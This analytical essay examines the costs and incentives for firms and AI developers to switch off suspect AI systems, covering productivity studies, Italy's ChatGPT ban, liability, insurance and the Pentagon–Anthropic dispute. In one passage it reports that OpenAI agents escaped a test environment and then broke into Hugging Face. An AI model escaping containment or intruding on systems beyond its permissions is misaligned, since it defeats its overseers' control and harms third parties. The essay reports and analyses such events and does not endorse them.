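McElheran and colleagues found that AI made factories less productive at first. Factories whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.33% less productive, meaning they produced less from the same labour, equipment and materials. A second method gave a loss of 44%, but only for factories that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise. These made up about 3% of the sample and were less digitised than average. When the researchers followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, which removes lasting differences between them, the loss was about 2%.

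Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster through 2021 than firms that didn't. Greater AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. A manufacturer that waited to adopt AI could have been ahead of its AI-using rivals for a few years and then fallen behind.

These data come mostly from before ChatGPT, and newer work is no more consistent. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that adoption raised labour productivity and profitability at Italian firms, with no detectable effect on total employment. In *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) estimated that AI raised productivity by 8.87% at companies that adopted it and lowered it by 0.7% at those that didn't, based on about 2,600 innovative American companies over the period 2011 to 2021. For a firm that goes without AI, the small 0.7% loss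 is the more relevant figure.

*Firm Data on AI* (Navarrete, Smietanka and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most companies used AI only lightly, mainly through subscriptions. Such a company could cancel its subscriptions after a warning without much trouble.

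A very large gain on one task can become a modest advantage for the whole firm. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. But developers with AI tools started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

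Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still have to do before software can be released. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a standard production function that gives both equal weight, if people do no extra work, multiplying the AI's contribution by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

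These figures imply that if a software company switched off its coding agents and its programmers went back to working as before, coding would fall by 64% but releases by only 23%.

### Whether firms without AI close more often

None of these studies compares how often firms with and without AI close, and no published study appears to show that firms without AI close more often than similar firms that use it. McElheran and colleagues could measure later growth only at firms that survived until 2021. If some adopters closed during the early slump, leaving them out makes adoption look better than it was.

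*Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) comes closest to making this comparison. It uses signs of AI adoption to help predict which firms will get into financial trouble, but these signs may reflect how a firm manages risk in general. It also cites research in which firms that relied heavily on AI were about 6.5% more inclined to take investment and financing risks.

Most American firms still go without AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% used it from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed puts the figure at just over 21% for the second quarter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year employed 32% of workers, because large firms use it more. The 69% in the executives' survey comes from a different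 set of firms in four countries.

Comparisons with older Census figures are unreliable. Until November 2025 the survey covered AI used to produce goods or services, and it now covers AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

About four firms in five still don't use AI, so researchers have plenty of firms to compare. McElheran and colleagues have already linked the Census Bureau's surveys to tax records that cover all American employers outside farming. A researcher could use the same records to match firms that use AI with firms that don't by size, age, industry and past profits, then count how many in each group had closed five years later. Without that matching, researchers would credit AI with the survival of firms that were likely to last anyway.

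### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service came back in late April. Because well-run and badly run firms lost access on the same day, rather than choosing to give it up, researchers could compare Italy with neighbouring countries without that choice skewing the results.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared professional programmers on GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italians who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely to publish a new release, but they then recovered. The drop was small in absolute terms, because such a programmer had only a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on any given day, and total activity did not change measurably.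 Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers had probably lost time finding ways round the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no overall effect on the amount or quality of output in the first four working days of the ban, though Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue, such as a reported bug. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days. Perhaps ChatGPT had been slowing them down with its mistakes or distracting them.

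Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) objected in *Beyond Code* that a few days is too short a window, because a cycle of designing, writing and testing software takes longer. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. They found that output fell by 6.4% when programmers lost access, and that less experienced programmers lost the most output, the opposite of Kreitmeir and Raschky's result.

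A loss of 6.4% for four weeks is about 0.5% of a year's output. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working and some Italians reached ChatGPT through foreign connections, so the loss might have been larger without these alternatives. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they had made little difference.

Investors reacted much more strongly. During the ban, shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Smaller firms lost more. Bertomeu suggests in WashU Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) that cheap AI tools help small businesses compete with much larger ones, which would explain their larger losses.

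A month's lost output can't explain a fall of 9%. A company valued at 20 times its yearly profit would lose only 0.4% of its value if it made no profit for a month. Investors may have expected a much longer ban, or stricter rules on AI generally. Exposed firms may also have lost value for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

Investors may also have had less information about Italian companies. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later paper on the same ban, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian financial analysts used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

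All of Italy lost access to ChatGPT at once, so an Italian bank did not have to compete with local rivals that still used it. The productivity studies measure how much less work people get done without the tool, but not how many customers a firm would lose if it alone stopped using it.

### Switching off after staff and routines have changed

Italy blocked ChatGPT four months after its release, when few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it. An organisation that never adopted AI still has people who do the work by hand, but a hospital that has replaced its pharmacists with AI no longer does.

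McElheran and colleagues found signs of this kind of loss at factories at least 25 years old, where one standard deviation more AI use reduced established management practices by 0.83 standard deviations. For example, ordinary workers were less likely to review production figures or know the production targets. They estimate that abandoning these practices explains roughly half of the productivity loss at older factories. The size of the effect is uncertain, but a factory that switched off its AI would not automatically regain its old routines.

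Some programmers already don't want to work without AI. When METR (2026) was running an experiment on how much AI speeds up software work, an increasing number of developers declined to take part for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. The refusals don't show that developers are unable to work without AI, but an employer who switches it off may still have to deal with unhappy staff.

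Suppose a bank earns $40 million a year from loans and pays 100 loan officers $100,000 each. It buys an AI system for $2 million a year and dismisses 80 of the officers, which saves it a net $6 million a year. If it switches the system off for a month, the remaining 20 officers can handle only a fifth of the applications. The bank then loses about $2.7 million in income, while a bank that had never bought the system would lose nothing.

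The first bank is still $3.3 million better off over the year. If its customers come back after each shutdown, it would have to switch its AI off for nearly ten weeks a year before going without AI would be more profitable. So a firm can gain a lot from AI, shut it down occasionally and still do better than a rival that never uses it.

However, shutting the system off has become much more expensive than in the first weeks, when all 100 loan officers still worked there. The bank could keep some loan officers in reserve, but each one costs $100,000 a year and saves only about $33,000 of income for every month the system is off. A bank that cares only about profit would keep none unless it expected the system to be off for more than three months a year.

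After an organisation dismisses employees who can do the work by hand, its managers may be less willing to switch off its AI systems at the next warning, even if they are just as worried as they would have been before. An analyst can look for this problem in advance by asking how many employees could do the work by hand and when they last did it.

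## Liability and insurance as costs of keeping a suspect system running

Liability can make it more expensive to keep running a suspect AI system than to stop. A hospital that has dismissed its pharmacists has a strong reason to ignore a warning about its AI, but if the system then harms patients, a court may make the hospital or the developer pay damages. At present, stopping is probably the less expensive choice mainly when a developer can withdraw one model or feature and keep selling the rest. A month without its main product would cost a frontier developer billions of dollars, and few lawsuits threaten to cost that much.

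### What changes once a firm knows

Under American negligence law, a firm pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Whether care was reasonable depends partly on what the firm knew or should have known, so keeping a system running is harder to defend after a credible warning. Many states also require a seller who learns of a serious danger after the sale to warn customers. They rarely require a recall unless a regulator has ordered one, so a developer might sometimes meet this duty by notifying customers and leaving the system on.

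Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish and deter. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto. In May 1972 a new Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing its driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw.

According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture when the car was hit from behind at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour, slightly above the likely speed of the crash. Managers who knew the test results went ahead without the changes.

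The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and gave Gray's family about $560,000. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981, according to EBSCO. Some accounts still use the larger figure, and Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010) corrects a newspaper story that said Ford had to pay all $125 million.

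The appeal court explained that a manufacturer might find it more profitable to treat compensation as a business expense than to fix a defect. Even with the punitive damages, Ford owed only about $6.6 million in this case, which is what it saved by leaving $15.30 worth of parts off 430,000 cars. On the approximately 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars that Ford recalled in 1978, the saving would have been $23 million. This award alone would not have made the safer design cheaper, though other lawsuits and the recall added to Ford's costs.

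Courts have since limited punitive damages more tightly. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A California court then reversed its approval of a $290 million punitive award against Ford in a case with about $5 million in compensation (discussed in FindLaw's *A Recent California Appellate Decision*). A developer's lawyers can therefore roughly estimate the most a known danger is likely to cost, which makes the danger easier to treat as a business expense.

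### Europe's new rules and America's chatbot lawsuits

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that was corrected by one day in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Earlier products stay under the old rules. Manufacturers are liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault, and Inside Privacy notes that people can now claim for psychological harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that a product was defective or caused the harm. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a missing security update can count as a defect, and companies can't escape liability through their contracts.

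The Directive provides compensation but no punitive damages, so a manufacturer's knowledge of a danger matters less than in America. It still matters somewhat, because many member states let a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is hard to argue after a warning. The Directive also covers only harm to individuals, so if an AI agent damaged a company's servers, the company would need another basis for its claim.

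In the United States, families have sued chatbot makers over suicides, murders and medical advice. The lawsuits rely on familiar claims such as negligence and strict product liability, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). No court appears to have decided after a full trial whether a chatbot maker must pay for a death.

The most prominent case to end so far is Megan Garcia's against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. She sued in October 2024 after her teenage son killed himself. Character.AI, its founders and Google settled her case and four others in January 2026 (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not available at the time. If they stay secret, other developers won't learn how much the settlements cost.

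A few months before the settlement, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, but it kept the service running for adults. The lawsuits probably contributed to the restriction, though bad publicity may have too.

The cases against OpenAI are still going on. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against the company, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). They concern GPT-4o, an older model. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, filed one of them. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI blames his death on his misuse of ChatGPT.

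A newer lawsuit resembles the story of Birch's dosing system. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for tapering from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days. She died around 12 February, two weeks after the judge coordinated the earlier cases. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

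The earlier lawsuits show that OpenAI knew of complaints about the model while Wan was using it. But those complaints concerned mental health and suicide, so a court might decide that they gave no warning about drug doses. If courts define a known danger narrowly, a developer can ignore many warnings before it becomes legally reckless to keep running the system.

The law is even less settled for AI agents, which act on computer systems with little supervision. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There seems to be no public record of Hugging Face suing OpenAI. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the British law firm Stewarts expects that a claimant would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to such a breach. This should be easier to show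 after a second similar intrusion than after the first.

American officials may not accept the defense that an agent acted on its own. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested in October that the developers or users who instruct agents would be liable. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports his remarks and Anthropic's warning to investors that the liability caps in its contracts might not hold up against claims over agents.

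### Whether insurers act as a brake

Insurance could make a company pay every year for the risk of a lawsuit that may be years away or never come. An insurer could charge Birch more than Alder because Birch ignores warnings. It could also require Birch to switch off its system after certain kinds of warning, or refuse to insure Birch at all. If hospitals bought only from insured suppliers, Birch would then lose customers long before any patient sued.

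Insurers mostly don't yet charge lower premiums to customers who handle AI carefully. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. An insurer that hasn't assessed a customer's use of AI can hardly base the premium on how careful that customer is.

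Insurers have started to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone.

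An AI exclusion in an insurance policy might make a business more careful, since it would have to pay for an AI accident itself. But it also removes the insurer's reason to check on the business. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, says it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions, so the exclusions may not spread as far as insurers want. Marsh acts for the buyers of insurance and has an interest in broad coverage.

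Even without an exclusion, a hospital may be less well insured once people stop checking the AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* considers an AI note-taker that makes a mistake in a patient's record. If a doctor reads the record and misses the mistake, malpractice insurance should pay. If the mistake goes straight into a prescription, payment is less certain. A hospital that dismissed its pharmacists could therefore save on wages but lose some of its insurance coverage, and not find out until after an accident.

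Some new insurance policies cover AI explicitly. They often require tests of a model's error rate, which gives developers a reason to let an outsider examine their systems. But the coverage limits are low. The reinsurer Munich Re covers model errors up to $50 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a cyber policy with a $5 million limit that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

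OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money for larger claims, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

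Insurers have little data on AI accidents, and they worry about many claims arriving at once. If 10,000 hospitals use the same model, one flaw could hurt patients at all of them. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its S-1, saying that every individual insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes the company's admission that it may be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Insurers' low limits suggest that these warnings are more than the usual caution in a prospectus.

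Inadequate insurance has not kept Anthropic from selling its models, and no insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer stop running one. Insurers could also make stopping cheaper. Food and car makers can already insure against the cost of a recall, and a similar policy could cover part of what Alder loses in a month without its system, though the insurer would want to see the warning before paying.

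### What a warning is worth in court

A firm that cares only about money would compare the cost of stopping with

$$\text{chance of harm} \times \text{damages} \times \text{chance of being held liable}$$

Suppose stopping for a month after a warning would cost Birch $5 million in profit. If it carries on, its system has a 5% chance of injuring patients, who would be entitled to $100 million in total. If nobody can prove that Birch saw the warning, a court is 40% likely to hold it liable. The expected damages are then 0.05 × $100 million × 0.4 = $2 million, so carrying on is cheaper.

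Suppose the patients' lawyers have an email showing that Birch's managers read the warning and did nothing. The chance of liability rises to 80%, and punitive damages double the bill to $200 million. Expected damages are now $8 million, so stopping is cheaper. These damages are in addition to the business Birch would lose after an accident, which the earlier break-even condition already counted.

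The same calculation gives a much weaker financial case for stopping a frontier developer's main product. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $183 million a day, so selling nothing for 30 days would cost it $5.5 billion. With the same 5% chance of harm and 80% chance of liability, stopping would save money only if damages exceeded $137 billion, which is more than the cash Anthropic held in June.

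A shutdown would cost Anthropic less than the lost revenue, because it would save some computing costs and could resume sales later. But even if the real cost were a quarter of that revenue, the damages would have to exceed $34 billion for a shutdown to save money. OpenAI probably lost far less by removing GPT-4o, since it could offer users newer models. Liability is much more likely to lead a company to withdraw a model it can replace than to lead OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT for a month.

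### When damages fail to deter

If Birch is worth only $100 million, it can't pay the full $200 million. Its expected cost therefore falls from $8 million to $4 million, and carrying on is cheaper again. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. They also have less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay themselves.

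This can make competition worse. If Alder is worth $1 billion and faces the same lawsuit, it would pay in full, so it stops while Birch carries on, even if the two firms are equally cautious and believe the same warning. Liability has made the richer firm more willing to stop, and the poorer firm can take its customers. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would narrow the gap, but only up to the limits that insurers are willing to sell.

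Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, nine months after the settlements. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions both the lawsuits over minors' deaths and the company's trouble earning revenue, so we can't conclude from the bankruptcy that liability closed the company. Bankruptcy usually puts lawsuits on hold and leaves injured people competing with other creditors. Garcia had also sued Google, which can pay far more.

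Anthropic could pay for nearly any ordinary accident. In a court judgment, shareholders could lose not only the company's cash but the business itself, which investors valued at more than a trillion dollars in November. But the accident might destroy much of that value before anyone collected. Once a disaster is large enough for shareholders to lose everything, a worse one adds nothing to their expected loss, so liability is least effective at deterring the most harmful accidents.

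Damages also fail to deter if nobody can trace the harm. Some patients who get a wrong dose would have been very ill anyway, and their families may never learn that an AI system chose the dose. If half the injured patients never sue, Birch's expected cost again falls to $4 million. The Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions should help in Europe, but only once somebody suspects the system.

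Courts can be slow, too. Nine years passed between the Pinto crash and the appeals court's decision, though Garcia's case took only 15 months because the defendants settled. If Birch can earn 10% a year on its money, it can cover an expected bill of $8 million due in nine years by setting aside only $3.4 million today, although courts may add interest. By the time the bill is due, the managers who ignored the warning may have left, and Birch may have taken most of Alder's customers.

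The threat of punitive damages can discourage firms from looking for dangers. Ford's crash tests became the main proof of what its managers knew. Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026) promotes the company's advice, written with Reed Smith, to keep routine safety work separate from investigations of severe incidents, which lawyers should direct and few people should see. This may protect a firm in court, but it could stop a warning from reaching the engineers who would have switched the system off.

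Insurance can have the same effect. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, pointed out that an insurer might cite an internal safety report to deny executives cover for personal liability. He meant this as a way to enforce the industry's voluntary safety agreement, but an executive could also respond by discouraging such reports.

A firm that refuses to look for dangers in its system also risks liability, because negligence covers dangers it should have found and strict liability doesn't depend on knowledge. American federal courts give some protection to firms that act on what they find, since plaintiffs can't use a later repair or withdrawal to prove negligence or a defect. California's courts don't apply that protection to strict liability claims, so lawyers in the coordinated cases against OpenAI may be able to cite the removal of GPT-4o as evidence.

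## Finding out whether customers and staff reward caution

Even without a lawsuit, stopping could also benefit a developer if customers and employees prefer companies that stop when they see a danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks such preferences already make the whole industry safer. AI researchers may well favour careful employers, but business customers seem to care more about keeping their service, which is a problem for a supplier that switches its systems off when in doubt.

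### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants AI companies to compete on safety, in what he calls a race to the top. His follow-up essay in November explains that when a developer becomes known for a responsible practice, some job candidates choose it for that reason. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then take more interest in the practice, presumably because they don't want to lose more people. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

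After Alder's two stops, the average willingness to stop in Alder and Birch's market had dropped from 50% to 42%. If losing a few good engineers led Birch to raise its own willingness from 10% to 23%, the average would return to 50% without Alder regaining any more hospitals. Birch now has most of the customers, so even a modest increase in its willingness raises the average considerably.

Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He sees a tension in his own strategy too, because Anthropic can do more to push its rivals to raise their standards when it leads, but its leading also speeds up the whole field.

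The best recent example of copying is OpenAI matching Anthropic's September pledge to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Mowshowitz praises both on thezvi, but says neither company has granted the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Attracting recruits may also have had little to do with OpenAI's decision. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so it had other reasons to look responsible. The pledges also don't commit either company to shutting down its AI systems.

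### What recruits' choices show

Amodei's main evidence is what new employees tell him. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, and many joined because of some responsible practice. He doesn't say how many or name the practices. He also hears mainly from people who accepted, so his sample would not include an engineer who chose OpenAI because Anthropic seemed too slow.

Mowshowitz worries that candidates mention a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about. Rivals that adopted the practice might still be safer for a while, but the effect would probably fade once they found hiring no easier.

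Some independent figures also favour Anthropic. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. It found that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. These figures don't isolate the effect of caution, because Anthropic was also growing quickly, its shares were gaining value and programmers liked its models.

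On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which could have provided a better test. If recruits care about willingness to stop, more of them should have turned Anthropic down afterwards. But the company's dispute with the Pentagon peaked the same week and made it look more principled, so hiring figures for that spring would reflect both effects.

A researcher could instead survey people who had offers from several developers and record the pay they turned down. Taking $300,000 at a cautious company over $500,000 elsewhere is better evidence that someone values caution than praising safety in a job interview. Staff are in some ways better placed than customers to reward a shutdown, since they may hear about it first and don't lose a service they depend on. However, employees who own shares bear part of the financial loss.

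### What buyers mean by a safe supplier

Customers can want a supplier that causes no accidents without wanting one that switches off its systems when in doubt. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argues that safety is part of what AI companies sell, and that OpenAI had to slow down because it wouldn't last long with unreliable products. This is a good commercial reason to delay releasing a model while customers keep using the old one, but a much weaker reason to switch off a system they already rely on.

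Suppose Alder's yearly stop leaves a hospital without a dosing system for a month, which costs the hospital $30,000. Birch never stops its system, but each year there is a 5% chance that the system causes an accident at the hospital. If the two systems are otherwise alike, choosing Alder saves the hospital money on average only when an accident would cost the hospital itself more than $600,000. The patients might lose far more than that, but if Birch or an insurer compensates them, the hospital has less financial reason to take their losses into account.

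If the hospital had a second supplier ready to take over, Alder's stop might cost it only $2,000. The hospital would then be better off with Alder if an accident would cost it more than $40,000. Customers with several suppliers can therefore reward caution at lower cost. But if the second supplier is Birch, patients would depend that month on a system whose maker ignores the kind of warning that made Alder stop.

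Many businesses could not cope so easily. The automation company Zapier polled 500 American executives, and 47% said that their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) also reports that their worries about being tied to a supplier included moving their data and relying too much on one company (46%), sudden price rises (41%) and a single point of failure (37%).

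These answers suggest strong demand for continuity. They are little evidence of whether customers want suppliers who are willing to shut down their AI systems, because the reported questions were about dependence on suppliers. Zapier also has an interest in customers worrying about relying on just one supplier, because its business is connecting different companies' software.

Cost was another common worry. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to realize how much they spent on Claude. If caution raises a supplier's prices, such customers may be hard to persuade.

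In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic abruptly disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the models came back after the department lifted the restrictions. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. He advises companies to use several suppliers and to assume that any of them can withdraw a model without warning. An analyst interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought foreign customers might gradually switch to models from their own countries.

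Anthropic was obeying an order, not acting on its own doubts, but a customer whose software has stopped working may not care much about the reason.

Contracts are better evidence than surveys because they show what customers will pay for. Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software company EA Global AI, advises customers signing long contracts to insist on exit rights and the ability to take their prompts and workflows elsewhere. Such terms protect a customer if its supplier shuts down its system. A customer that wanted the supplier to do so would instead ask for terms such as a duty to suspend the system after a credible warning.

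An analyst should also check whether contracts penalise safety stops. If Alder promises that its system will be available 99.9% of the time, the system can be off for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Unless the contract exempts safety stops, Alder has to compensate its customers if a stop pushes downtime past that limit.

Anthropic's customers could act on their preferences quickly. In the first half of 2026, 83% of its revenue depended on how much customers used its models, and many of its main customers had no long-term contract. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue between January and September, so a few customers could noticeably reward or punish the company.

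### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for a safety policy. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

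According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared its products a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered the products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. The government had never before publicly applied this label to an American company.

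The dispute was about limits on use, and Anthropic had not switched anything off. But the government also worried about losing access. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes the Justice Department's argument that Anthropic's restrictions risked disabling military systems during operations. A military customer with that fear is unlikely to be reassured by a supplier that promises to shut down its systems whenever it sees a danger.

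Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, a federal judge blocked one designation in March and set it aside in August. The law behind that designation covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, but the judge found that Anthropic had merely enforced its contract in good faith. The judge also ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, according to Nolan.

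An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this includes training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

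National Law Review points out that, by this reasoning, the government could treat an ordinary software company as a supply-chain risk because it can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. Presumably the government could do the same to a developer that can switch off its model for safety reasons. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive manipulation.

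*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

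The case may already affect other developers. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that companies can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. If they are right, rivals may avoid a practice because they saw Anthropic suffer for it, which would reverse the race to the top.

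### What the dispute did to Anthropic's sales

Anthropic's executives said early on that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars, but its revenue shows no such loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives separate figures for the second and third quarters.

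| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First (dispute begins) | about $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | $11.56 billion | about 144% |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% |

The direct loss was bound to be small because government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The entire Pentagon contract was worth little more than one day of third-quarter sales. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on thezvi.

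An indirect loss could still be large. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $2 billion in commercial sales, that would be about 7% of its revenue for the two quarters, and it could easily go unnoticed in growth this uneven. Some people may also have bought Claude because they admired the company's refusal, which would offset losses elsewhere.

Any loss should be easiest to find among defence contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Claude risk breaching their contracts. Some may drop it entirely rather than work out which uses the ban covers. An analyst could compare how their spending on Claude changed after February with the change at similar companies that do no defence work.

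### Caution as an example or as marketing

Mowshowitz objects to the race to the top mainly because rivals could copy Anthropic and still be unsafe. He considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and thinks that the company, by racing to stay ahead, also draws others into a race to superintelligence. Amodei admits that a company can set an example without leading, though he thinks this works less well.

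Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer, argues instead that announced caution is marketing. It objects that outsiders can't check the dates of the delayed training run. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it was delaying the run by more than a month. The filing listed the delay as a business risk, but Amodei's essay five weeks later presented it as an example for the industry to follow.

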